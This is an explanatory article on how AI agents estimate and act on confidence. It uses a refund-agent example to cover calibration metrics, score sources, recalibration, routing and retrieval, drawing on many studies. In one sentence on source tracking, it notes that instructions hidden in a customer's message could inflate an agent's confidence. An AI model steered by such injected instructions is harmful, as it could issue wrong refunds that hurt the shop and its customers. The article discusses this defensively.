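# Combining confidence, verification, routing and retrieval in reliable AI agents

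## The parts of a confidence-aware agent and the problem of combining them

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps, calling tools and reading what they return. An agent's mistakes can lead to a wrong payment or a cancelled flight, so researchers have developed ways for it to estimate how likely it is to be right and to act on that estimate. It can look something up, check its work, pass the case to a stronger model or a person, or decline to act. Each of these abilities has its own literature, methods and test sets. It is harder to tell whether a system that combines them all is dependable than whether each one works alone.

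### A refund request

A customer-service agent at an online shop might receive a refund request for headphones that were bought five weeks ago and now crackle in one ear. The agent reads the request, looks up the order, retrieves the shop's refund policy, decides whether the purchase is eligible, checks that decision and issues any refund due. If the policy gives customers 30 days to change their minds but a year to return faulty goods, the agent must find the rule about faults and treat crackling as a fault to decide correctly.

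The agent's trajectory is the full sequence of its actions and observations. Here it consists of the order lookup, the record returned, the search, the policy page, the decision, the check and the payment. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* sorts an agent's tools by what they do. Data tools fetch context, for example from a transaction database. Action tools change something, such as by updating a record or handing a ticket to a human. An agent can also serve as a tool for another agent, and the guide's example is a refund agent.

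Retrieval means fetching outside text for the model to use. The refund agent needs it because the shop's current policy may not be in the model's training data. A confidence score estimates how reliable an answer, a step or a whole run is. For example, the agent might give the decision "eligible" a score of 0.85. A verifier accepts or rejects a candidate answer or action. Here it could be three lines of code that compare the purchase date with the time limit, or a second model that rereads the policy. The router is the rule that picks which model, tool or person handles the next step. Abstention means declining to answer or act because confidence is too low. In this case, the agent doesn't issue the refund and a person takes over.

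Developers often arrange such parts as a cascade, a series of stages that each either answer or pass the case on. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a small cascade built around a model that grades answers. The grader first gives a verdict from its own knowledge. If its uncertainty is at or below a threshold, the system keeps that verdict without searching. Otherwise, the system searches the web, adds the top results to the prompt and has the model grade again. If the new verdict doesn't pass a separate threshold, the system abstains.

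Chen, Liu and Yu (2026), in *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?*, also tested something close to the whole refund agent. They used τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent talks with a customer and changes the firm's records. Their router leaves simple sessions on a path that takes little compute and sends entangled ones to a stricter path, such as a session where the customer wants to exchange an item if the replacement is in stock and get a refund otherwise. On the stricter path, a verifier checks each change to the records before it goes through, to see whether it targets the right order, has the right scope, or would block something the customer still needs.

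In retail, the routed system did better on the entangled tasks in all three configurations tested. A task counted as passed if most attempts succeeded. Results over the full set of retail tasks were mixed, which Chen and colleagues consider consistent with a design that adds control only where a request needs it. But they chose the entangled tasks by looking at transcripts of the ordinary agent, so the mixed overall result deserves at least as much weight as the improvement on those tasks.

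Service agents fail in fairly predictable ways. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists four: giving wrong information, breaking policies, leaving transactions unfinished and misunderstanding customers. A useful confidence score would be low in exactly those cases.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are two separate properties of a confidence score. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. If a score is well calibrated, about 80% of the cases given 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right cases above wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it by AUROC, the probability that a random right case has a higher score than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

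Two more measures come up constantly. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups the cases into bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of right answers, and averages those gaps, with larger bins counting for more. The Brier score is the average squared distance between score and outcome, so lower is better:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Brier = (1 / n) · Σᵢ (cᵢ − Yᵢ)²

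Here n is the number of cases, nₘ the number in bin m, cᵢ the score of case i, and Yᵢ is 1 if case i is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Say the refund agent has decided ten cases, seven of them correctly. Here are three ways it could have scored them, with each distinct score as its own bin. (Ten cases are far too few for a real estimate, but they keep the arithmetic short.)

| Scores on the same ten decisions | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
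|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 for all ten | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 for the seven right, 0.90 for the three wrong | 0.28 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 1.00 for five right; 0.40 for the other five, of which two are right | 0 | 0.12 | 0.86 |

A constant confidence score of 0.70 is perfectly calibrated when seven in ten decisions are right, but it can't separate the right decisions from the wrong ones, because any threshold lets through either all ten or none. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* about any score that simply repeats the overall success rate.

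The 0.99/0.90 scores have the opposite problem. They rank every right decision above every wrong one but are far too high for the wrong ones. A shop that acts on everything above 0.80 will make all three mistakes. If it has labelled past cases, it can learn to raise the threshold to 0.95 or map 0.90 to something near zero, and then it has an excellent score. Remapping can often fix poor calibration in this way, but it can't add discrimination to a score that lacks it. Remapping the constant 0.70 would still give every decision the same score.

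The Brier score mixes the two properties, and a decomposition that Lin and colleagues credit to Murphy separates them. The Brier score equals a reliability term (how far each bin's score is from its accuracy), minus a resolution term (how far the bins' accuracies spread around the overall rate), plus a term that depends only on the overall rate. With seven right out of ten, that last term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The constant score has zero reliability error and zero resolution, so its Brier score is 0.21. The scores in the bottom row also have zero reliability error, but their resolution is 0.09, so their Brier score is 0.21 − 0.09 = 0.12.

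With a threshold of 0.80 on that bottom row, the agent acts on five decisions, all correct, and passes the other five to a person, including two that it had right. Its coverage, the share of cases it handles itself, is 50%. If one of the five decisions it acted on had been wrong, the accepted error rate would be 10% of all cases or 20% of accepted cases. Both figures are correct, but a reader who doesn't know which denominator was used can misjudge the rate by a factor of two.

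ECE depends on how many bins the evaluator uses and where their edges lie, and Lin and colleagues note that this choice can change which method scores best. AUROC measured across many customers can also mislead about how well an agent chooses between answers in a single case. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, report that methods with good overall calibration often struggle to tell right from wrong reasoning on a single question. The refund agent needs that ability if it drafts three decisions on the same headphones and has to pick one.

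### The control loop

A score has no effect until a rule uses it. *Confidence as Control*, a 2026 preprint survey by Li, Zhou and colleagues, describes how scores are used as one general loop, which the refund agent can illustrate.

The loop starts from a state, which is everything the system has to work with: the customer's message, the order record, the policy pages found so far, the available tools and the remaining budget. One unit within that state, here the decision "eligible", gets a score, say 0.85. The system may then transform the score. If past decisions with scores around 0.85 were right only 70% of the time, it can replace 0.85 with 0.70. A rule then turns the score into an action. Li and colleagues call this rule the policy, which is separate from the shop's refund policy. The rule might be to pay at 0.90 or above, search again between 0.50 and 0.90, and call a person below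 that. At 0.70, the agent searches again and finds the page on faulty goods. That page becomes part of a new state, and the loop starts over.

In the survey's notation, the unit u gets a score κₜ(u; ξₜ) in state ξₜ at step t, and the rest of the loop is

κ̃ₜ = Tₜ(κₜ),  aₜ ∼ δₜ(· | ξₜ, Uₜ, κ̃ₜ),  ξₜ₊₁ = Fₜ(ξₜ, aₜ)

where Uₜ is the set of units under consideration, Tₜ the transformation, δₜ the policy, aₜ the action and Fₜ whatever turns the old state into the new one.

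Li and colleagues then sort methods along three axes. The first is the source of the score: the model itself, agreement among several sampled answers, a separate scorer such as a verifier, feedback from tools and the environment, or a mixture. The second is the size of the unit, from a single token (a word or piece of a word) to a full trajectory. The third is what the score is used for, such as picking a candidate, weighting votes, dividing a compute budget, or deciding whether to continue or stop. The same template covers work quite unlike a refund agent's. When developers select training data, for instance, the unit is a training example and the action is to keep or discard it.

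The template is this general because the confidence score must meet only a few requirements. The score can be a probability, a stated percentage, a reward model's output or a measure of disagreement, as long as it bears on reliability and changes a later decision. The loop is therefore useful for tracing where scores go in a system, but it does not establish what they mean, or whether a correction fitted to first-pass scores still holds after the agent has searched again and the state has changed.

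### Mature parts and an unsolved whole

*Open Challenges*, a companion page to the survey, puts the literature behind this template at more than 200 papers in six areas: training, inference, routing, retrieval, risk control and agents. Work in all six already uses confidence to guide some part of the process, but Li and colleagues list five basic problems as open: shared meaning, composition, source tracking, decision-aware evaluation and robustness. They name composition as the main problem for agents because current work typically calibrates one layer at a time.

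It seems odd that there are good methods for scoring, retrieving, verifying and routing, but no good method for doing all four.

Lin and colleagues use "mature" to describe methods that score a single answer to a single question. These methods are established and have benchmarks, and researchers increasingly understand how they fail, but problems remain. For example, longer answers have a lower total probability and are also wrong more often, so a probability-based score can look predictive merely because it tracks length. Adjusting for length reduces this well-known problem but does not remove it. Work on agents is much newer and hardly appears before 2024 in the 120 papers that Lin and colleagues classified.

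The refund agent's stated confidence of 0.85, a verifier's score of 0.90 and a search engine's relevance score of 0.60 all count as confidence in the survey's broad sense, but they may not estimate the same thing. Composition is the problem of combining the scores for individual steps into a score for the whole refund. Even if every step's score is well calibrated, the combined score may not be. Multiplying the parts' reliabilities works only if their failures are independent. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) tested that assumption on 18,000 runs of a two-agent handoff and found that the link between the two agents' outcomes weakened significantly when the second agent ran on a different model. In practice, a reviewer agent is very often the same model as the writer with a different prompt.

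Source tracking matters when the scores disagree. If the agent is 90% sure that the headphones qualify, the shop would want to know whether that confidence is based on the policy page or on the model's memory of another shop's rules. Instructions hidden in a customer's message might raise the agent's own score while the verifier's stays sound, and a system that averages the two can no longer detect the disagreement. Even when the agent is right to search, it still has to decide whether to believe the result, since the policy page it finds may be outdated. Zhang and colleagues observe that most methods address when to call a tool but not how to handle errors in what the tool returns.

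Decision-aware evaluation means testing a score on the decision it controls. For an agent that is right 70% of the time, a constant score of 0.70 would be perfectly calibrated but useless for routing, because it is the same for every request. An agent that abstains on 80% of requests may rarely be wrong, but the shop would still have to hire people for most of the work. Robustness concerns what still works after a change. If the shop swaps in a new model or rewrites the prompt, the thresholds it chose for the old system may not suit the new one.

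There is some direct evidence that skill at the separate jobs does not guarantee skill at combining them. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, note that most benchmarks test retrieval or tool use independently, and built a benchmark that requires both. Its 97 simulated banking-support tasks draw on 698 documents, and the average task needs about 19 of them and nine or ten tool calls. In their March 2026 results, the best setup, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, completed 25.5% of tasks on a single attempt. No setup scored above 13.4% when a task counted only if all four attempts succeeded. When the researchers put the necessary documents directly into the prompt, the best model, Claude-4.5-Opus, reached only 39.7%.

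Newer models do considerably better. Qwen3.8 Max ranks first on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, but it still fails nearly half the tasks. The benchmark measures task completion and not confidence, so its results cannot distinguish failures caused by weak reasoning about bank rules from those caused by components that work poorly together. The 39.7% result does rule out the explanation that the agents failed only because the search failed.

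## Where confidence scores come from and why they cannot be swapped

The refund agent's score of 0.85 could have come from any of six kinds of estimator. They need different inputs and very different amounts of computation, and 0.85 from one kind does not mean the same as 0.85 from another.

### Six sources of a score

| Source | Input | Output | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probability of each token in the answer | A number from 0 to 1 | Almost nothing, if the provider exposes the probabilities |
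| Stated confidence | A request for a number in the prompt | A percentage in the reply | A few extra tokens |
| Agreement among samples | Several answers to the same question | The share that match the most common answer | One full answer per sample |
| Semantic entropy | Several answers, grouped by meaning | An uncertainty from 0 upwards | The samples plus the grouping |
| Probe of internal states | The model's hidden activations | An estimated probability of being right | Almost nothing after training, which takes labelled answers and access to the model's internals |
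| Separate model | The question and a candidate answer | A probability, a grade or an unbounded reward | One run of the other model |

A model assigns a probability to every token it writes. A common score for an answer of L tokens is the geometric mean of those probabilities:

c = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_L)^(1/L)

Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give a score of about 0.71. The score depends heavily on the text before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) took answers from five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets and changed only the prompt before each answer. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, so the prompt changed how the answers ranked as well as the level of their scores.

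Stated confidence is the easiest score to get from a closed model, because the developer only has to ask for it. It also depends on more than correctness. When Kim and Kang asked models to rate answers, the models gave correct answers only 0.056 more confidence on average than plausible wrong ones. On trivia questions, replacing one accepted spelling of the right answer with the dataset's standard form raised confidence by 0.114.

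To measure agreement among samples, the system asks the same question several times and counts how many answers match. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs with 50 samples per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and much stronger models have replaced it, so the 48% is a historical figure. The mechanism is still relevant, because if a model misreads a question the same way every time, its answers will all match. Ding's smaller, exploratory check on three Claude models, including Opus 4.7, found the same kind of overconfidence.

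Simple matching breaks down when one answer can take many wordings. Semantic entropy, which Li and colleagues credit to Farquhar and colleagues (2024), groups the samples by meaning first. If p(c) is the share of samples in meaning group c, then

SE = −Σ_c p(c) · ln p(c)

Suppose the refund agent answers "How long does the cover for faults last?" five times, with "one year", "12 months", "365 days", "30 days" and "two years". As strings, all five differ, and the entropy is ln 5, or 1.61. By meaning, there is one group of three and two groups of one:

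SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.95

If the last answer had been "a month" instead of "two years", the answers would form groups of three and two, and the entropy would be 0.67. Agreement on the most common meaning would still be 60%, so the two measures can differ even with five samples. If all five answers had the same meaning, the entropy would be 0, even if that meaning were wrong.

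A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's hidden activations. Developers usually train it on answers labelled right or wrong, but Li and colleagues also describe probes that predict semantic entropy from a single answer, without repeated sampling. Probes may detect information that is missing from the model's stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that models encode a calibration signal and their stated confidence in geometrically unrelated directions. But Li and colleagues note that many detectors of wrong answers, including probes, transfer unevenly between domains, especially from biographical facts to mathematics.

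The separate model can be a verifier, a judge or a reward model (a model trained to predict which outputs people or tests would prefer). Some score a finished answer. A process reward model scores unfinished reasoning, and its score can estimate the chance that the reasoning will lead to a right answer. These models also make mistakes. Li and colleagues report that process reward models can be overconfident on unfamiliar reasoning.

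### Stated confidence in frontier models

A small model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. *Distilling Self-Consistency* reports that instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence whether they are right or wrong. Among larger models, the usefulness of stated confidence varies a great deal.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 commercial models 200 private multiple-choice questions, including 50 that nobody could answer without having seen a particular object or event. Guessing at random and honestly stating 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored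 0.367. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so this isn't a pure ranking of calibration. On a task of filling gaps in proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, and much larger ones for the other models.

Newer models can still be badly overconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had six frontier agents search a folder of invented financial documents to answer 41 questions, three times each. When the folder held only relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of 90 or more. Its confidence averaged 98.5, but 83% of the answers were right. Claude Fable 5 was much better calibrated. Among its answers with a confidence of 90 or more, the average confidence was 94.5 and 95% were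 right. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents, those figures fell to 93.5 and 89%. The automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their wording, so the true gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence and accuracy is probably somewhat smaller.

The gap was far larger in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra chose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave at least a 50% chance of solving, then tried to solve them. On the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, its average forecast was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). The AUROC was nevertheless 0.714, though this is a rough estimate because there were so few successes. The model solved four of the 17 problems with forecasts of 75% or more, compared with five of the other 70. A mathematician with limited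 computing time would therefore do better to start with the problems that have the highest forecasts.

### Stated confidence in agents

Agents show the same pattern on much more ordinary tasks. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested five models on three standard benchmarks: WebShop, where an agent buys a product that fits a description; ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores; and REAL, which simulates 11 websites. Each combination of prompt and benchmark had 100 tasks. After every action, the agent stated its confidence that the action would help to complete the task. These are the WebShop results with the simplest prompt, using the confidence stated at the last step:

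| Model | AUROC | ECE | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 32% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 0.79 | 0.45 | 23% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 23% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.87 | 0.52 | 15% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.86 | 0.70 | 9% |

Confidence exceeded success throughout the range, so the ECE here is roughly average confidence minus the success rate. GPT-5.1 succeeded in 32% of runs, so its average confidence must have been about 0.80. Its ECE ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 across three prompts and five sets of tasks (the three benchmarks and two altered versions).

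Matsnev concludes that such scores are useful for ranking runs but are not probabilities, and the WebShop results support this well. REAL is a partial exception, because GPT-5.1's AUROC there was 0.42, worse than chance, with the simplest prompt and 0.71 with a prompt that kept earlier confidence scores in the agent's history. How well an agent's scores rank its runs therefore needs to be checked on its own tasks before anyone relies on the ranking.

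Matsnev's own method has the agent report a second number, its uncertainty about whether the request is complete. An agent told to "find me a shirt" may be sure that its next click is sensible and still not know what size the customer wants. In a version of ALFWorld altered so that half of the requests were incomplete, GPT-5.1 had to ask for clarification on exactly those. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its questions that were warranted with the share of incomplete requests it caught, rose from 0.37 to 0.64 with the second number. The extra reporting may also lower task success. Average success over all models and tasks fell from 28.6% with the simplest prompt to 27.0% with the two-number prompt, a small difference that Matsnev attributes to the extra demands on the model's reasoning.

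### Recalibration

Recalibration uses labelled past cases to remap the whole range of scores. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two parameters, a and b, to the raw score s:

c′ = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·s + b))

Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as the score s rises. It can follow more irregular shapes, but it gives every score on the same step the same value. Histogram binning replaces each score with the success rate in its bin. Temperature scaling uses a single parameter to change only how extreme the scores are. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), the first three methods were within about 0.03 of each other in expected calibration error (ECE), and temperature scaling was generally ineffective.

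Recalibration can need few labels. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes a trained estimator for models available only through an interface. The estimator's ECE was 0.271 on kinds of questions missing from its training data. Platt scaling with about 100 labelled examples from the new domain cut this to 0.050, and isotonic regression cut it to 0.080.

However, remapping can't add discrimination, as the constant score of 0.70 showed. Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, describe what such a score can hide: a model with the same confidence in every answer may make all its errors by confusing minutes with hours, so a person who looked at the questions could predict every one. They split the expected Brier score into three parts:

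Brier = outcome noise + information hidden by the score + mapping error

Outcome noise is the variation in correctness that nobody could predict from the available inputs. Hidden information is information about correctness that is present in the inputs but missing from the score. Remapping the score reduces only the mapping error, so it leaves both of these unchanged.

### Three meanings of 0.9

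A stated confidence of 0.9 is the number a model writes after a particular prompt. 90% agreement among repeated answers means that the model would probably give the same answer again. A verifier's score of 0.9 rates one candidate against the criteria it was trained or instructed to apply. For the headphones, the verifier might check only whether the purchase date falls within the time limit.

They also fail on different cases. The stated score can be high for almost every answer, as it was for GPT-5.6 Sol on documents. Agreement is high when the agent misremembers the shop's policy the same way ten times. The date check passes a refund that goes to the wrong order.

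Averaging the scores can destroy what each one contributes. Suppose the refund agent drafts each decision ten times (refund, repair or refusal), and a verifier compares the most common decision with the policy page. The shop looks at 200 past cases, with invented numbers:

| Cases | Agreement | Verifier | Average | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 30% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 90% |

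In the first group, the agent keeps applying another shop's rule and the verifier finds little support for it on the page, so the agent should look up the policy again. In the second, a muddled message makes the drafts vary, but the leading decision fits the policy, so the agent can probably go ahead. Averaging the scores gives 0.7 for both groups, so the agent would handle them the same way.

Remapping the average score hardly helps. Since 60% of the decisions are right overall, remapping changes 0.7 to 0.6, which lowers the Brier score only from 0.25 to 0.24. If the shop keeps the two scores separate, it can assign 0.3 to the first group and 0.9 to the second, which lowers the Brier score to 0.15. In Dey and colleagues' terms, 0.01 of the original Brier score was mapping error, and 0.09 was due to information lost by averaging.

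Ding averaged the ranks of several confidence signals on 50 GPQA questions with GPT-4.1 mini. ECE fell to 0.13, from 0.30 for agreement alone, while the correlation with correctness stayed about the same (0.30 against 0.31). Fifty questions are too few to settle much, but the result shows that a combined score can look much better calibrated without ranking answers any better.

### The case for one shared scale

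Many of these difficulties seem to disappear if developers recalibrate every score against the same outcome, such as "a reviewer would approve this refund". A score of 0.9 from any source then means about 90% of cases with that score turned out right. A router can compare the scores, and the shop can weigh a 10% risk of wrongly paying out $80, an expected loss of $8, against the cost of a human review. The *Pinocchio* result suggests that recalibration might take only about 100 labels per source.

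The objection is that a mapping is reliable only under the conditions that produced it. In Kim and Kang's tests, a mapping learned under one prompt did not carry over to another, even though the answers were the same. A search adds text to the prompt, so a mapping learned without that text may also fail. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a study of mathematical questions, found that mappings transfer asymmetrically between datasets and models, so one learned on A may work on B while one learned on B fails on A. The GPT-5.6 results show that no single mapping would suit both document questions and conjectures. On document questions, answers given with around 98% confidence were right more than 80% of the time. On conjectures, the Ultra version solved three of the eight problems it rated from 80% to 89%, and two of the 42 it rated from 50% to 59%.

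Developers can refit the mapping after each change, but fresh labels take time to collect, and it may take weeks to learn that a refund was wrong. Dey and colleagues propose refitting without new labels. They train a probe on old labelled answers, run it on unlabelled answers from the new setting, and fit the new mapping to the probe's predictions. The probe's errors are harmless if they cancel out among answers with the same original score. If the probe consistently overestimates at some score, the new mapping will too, however many unlabelled answers are used. They therefore still test the result on some labelled cases from the new setting before adopting it. They also found that lower prediction error does not necessarily lead to better choices about which answers to review.

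A shared scale is worth having for a stable system with a steady supply of labels, but it does not make the scores interchangeable. After recalibration, the agent's stated confidence might be 0.9 for the headphones and the verifier's score 0.6, and both could be perfectly calibrated. That would mean the agent decided correctly on 90% of all past requests with that stated confidence and on 60% of all those with that verifier score. Neither figure gives the success rate for requests that had both scores, and the shop can estimate that rate only if it kept the two scores separately.

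## How retrieval uses confidence and changes it

An agent often searches because its confidence is low, and the text it finds then changes that confidence. For the headphones, the agent might give "eligible" a confidence of 0.60 from memory, search the shop's site, and give 0.90 after reading a policy page. The rise makes sense if the page covers faulty goods, but the agent's confidence may also rise after it reads an irrelevant page, such as one about gift cards.

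### Three retrieval decisions

An agent with a search tool has to decide whether to search, which passages to keep, and whether those passages support its answer.

FLARE (2023) decides during writing whether to search. As Lin and colleagues describe it, the model drafts its next sentence, and if any token in the draft has a probability below a threshold, the system builds a query from the draft and searches. *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026) trains an agent to make this choice at every step. The training method estimates how reliable the agent would be with the information it already has, compares that estimate with a reference value, and uses the result to teach the agent when to search. An agent searches too little if it overestimates its reliability and too much if it underestimates it.

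Two methods from 2024 help choose passages. CRAG checks how reliable the retrieved text looks and takes corrective action if it looks poor. CONFLARE uses labelled examples to set a cut-off on the similarity between question and passage, so that the supporting passage is kept with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Lin and colleagues warn that this guarantee can weaken when the retrieval conditions change. *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves all the passages in the prompt but trains the model to judge whether each one can answer the question before it states its confidence.

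Self-RAG (2024) trains a model to write special markers as it works, including one for whether the passages support the answer. EvidentialRAG (2026) goes further and tracks how much evidence there is for each candidate answer. Two passages for "30 days" and two for "one year" give the same even split as no passages at all, but the total amount of evidence differs. The system answers directly when the passages agree, explains the disagreement when it matters, and abstains when the evidence can't support a responsible answer.

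### What a confidence trigger gains

A search can turn a wrong answer into a right one, but it can also spoil a right answer. A trigger is useful only if it picks the questions where searching helps. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, call the shares of answers rescued and spoiled the rescue rate and the harm rate. They prove that a perfect trigger would beat the better of "always search" and "never search" by exactly

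maximum gain = min(rescue rate, harm rate)

When Qwen3-8B answered trivia questions with five passages from a Wikipedia index, the passages changed 14.7% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.2% from right to wrong. Always searching therefore raised accuracy only from 54.1% to 55.5%, while a perfect trigger, which would search only when the passages corrected the answer, would have reached about 69%. When each question came with its own small pool of passages, which usually contained the answer, five passages made only 2% to 4% of answers change from right to wrong, and always searching was almost as good as a perfect trigger.

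Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026), in *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, tested stated confidence as a trigger for retrieval on newer models. In July 2026 they gave 3,000 questions from six public datasets to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model first answered from memory and stated its confidence. If the confidence was below a threshold, the system fetched up to five passages and asked the question again. Otherwise, it kept the first answer.

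For comparison, the paper also calculates how the system would have performed if it had searched on the same number of randomly chosen questions. F1 here measures the word overlap between the system's answer and the reference answer.

| When the system searches | F1 | Passages per question |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.401 | 0 |
| Always | 0.467 | 4.97 |
| On randomly chosen questions | 0.459 | 3.93 |
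| When stated confidence is low | 0.483 | 3.95 |
| When it helps, chosen in hindsight | 0.523 | 3.97 |

Using confidence to choose which questions to search on beat choosing at random in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.024 on average. Some of that gain probably didn't come from choosing the right questions. GPT-5.5 searched on 98.5% of questions, yet its F1 averaged 0.016 higher than when it always searched. Differences between the prompts or random variation between runs could explain this. After correction for multiple tests, only three of the 18 differences between using confidence and always searching were significant, and one of those favoured always searching.

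The scores were useful for ranking but poor as probabilities. GPT-5.5's average confidence was 0.85, although only 36% of its answers exactly matched the reference. Across all three models, low confidence predicted, with an AUROC of 0.63, which questions would benefit from a search. The same threshold also led to very different search rates between models. At a threshold of 1.0, where a model searches unless it states complete confidence, GPT-5.5 searched on 98.5% of questions and Gemini on 62.8%.

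Checking confidence before searching also takes tokens and time. Sah and colleagues' system retrieved 20% fewer passages than always searching but used 28% more tokens, because every question needed a first answer. In Dong and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-8B and Wikipedia, a first answer took about 107 milliseconds, compared with 132 for searching and reading one passage. A confidence check would have to skip the search on more than about 81% of questions to save time.

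Dong and colleagues also found that confidence is much more useful for deciding whether to search than for deciding how much to read. Confidence in the answer from memory predicted, with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.74, whether one passage would help or harm. For the choice between one passage and five, the AUROC was only 0.44 to 0.58. In two of the seven settings, the search engine's similarity scores were a better guide to that second choice.

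### How search raises confidence in wrong answers

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, asked whether all tools affect confidence in the same way. They compared three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct: one without tools, one prompted to use a tool, and one trained to use it. The model could search for general-knowledge questions and run Python code for mathematics. The researchers then took the questions that all three versions got wrong and measured the average confidence in those wrong answers:

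| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues attribute this difference to feedback. A faulty program may crash or produce an error message, which is evidence of a mistake. A search nearly always returns something, and the results often share words with the question even when they don't answer it. The model may also treat having searched as a sign that its answer is well researched.

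The explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't isolate it because the tool and the type of question changed together. Some of the difference may come from mathematics rather than code. The model is also very small by current standards.

Search can make a model more confident in its wrong answers without worsening its overall calibration, because it also makes wrong answers rarer. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose from 15.5% without tools to 43.1% with search training. A model that is right 15.5% of the time and has a confidence of around 0.88 is overconfident by roughly 0.7. The trained search agent's ECE was 0.528, which is still terrible but probably better than before. However, the remaining errors are harder to find by looking for low confidence.

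As a remedy, Xuan and colleagues trained the agent on a reward that depends on both correctness and stated confidence. A simple version gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the squared gap between confidence and outcome. With zero confidence, a right answer and a wrong one then both earn 0, so the agent can avoid penalties without learning to answer well. Accuracy on Natural Questions fell to 22.3% with this reward. Their preferred version keeps the two cases apart. With stated confidence q and positive constants β₁ and β₂, the reward is

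right answer: 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)

wrong answer: −β₂q²

A right answer now always earns at least 1, and a wrong one earns at most 0. For the same small model, accuracy on Natural Questions was 45.5%, ECE fell from 0.528 to 0.303, and AUROC rose from 0.600 to 0.699. The higher AUROC means training did more than lower every confidence score. But an ECE of 0.303 is still far too high for an agent that pays refunds based on its stated confidence.

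### Misleading and irrelevant passages

Liu and colleagues tested which kinds of text worsen calibration. They gave models a passage with the right answer, either alone or with two unhelpful passages. When the extra passages supported a wrong answer, ECE rose by about a third in both models for which they report this comparison, Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model of the same size. Average confidence barely changed, so it gave little sign that the passages disagreed.

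Irrelevant passages raised average confidence and reduced AUROC by 8.6% for Llama and 15.7% for the DeepSeek model. Adding text seems to increase these models' confidence regardless of what the text contains.

The training method uses about 2,000 examples in which the model judges each passage, then whether the passages agree, and only then gives an answer and a confidence. Across four datasets, this reduced Llama's average ECE from 0.411 to 0.266 and raised its AUROC from 0.605 to 0.751. Putting the same rules in the prompt without training reduced ECE to 0.314, so a developer who can't retrain the model may still get part of the benefit.

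Retrieved text can also cause a model to get questions wrong that it could answer correctly from memory. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on the 74 questions out of 100 that it could answer correctly from memory. With three misleading passages, it got 57% of them wrong. With three ordinary Wikipedia passages, it still got 38% wrong, so misinformation explains only part of the problem. In ratings done by hand, wrong answers also sounded more assertive when the passages were misleading.

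### Evidence that search helps

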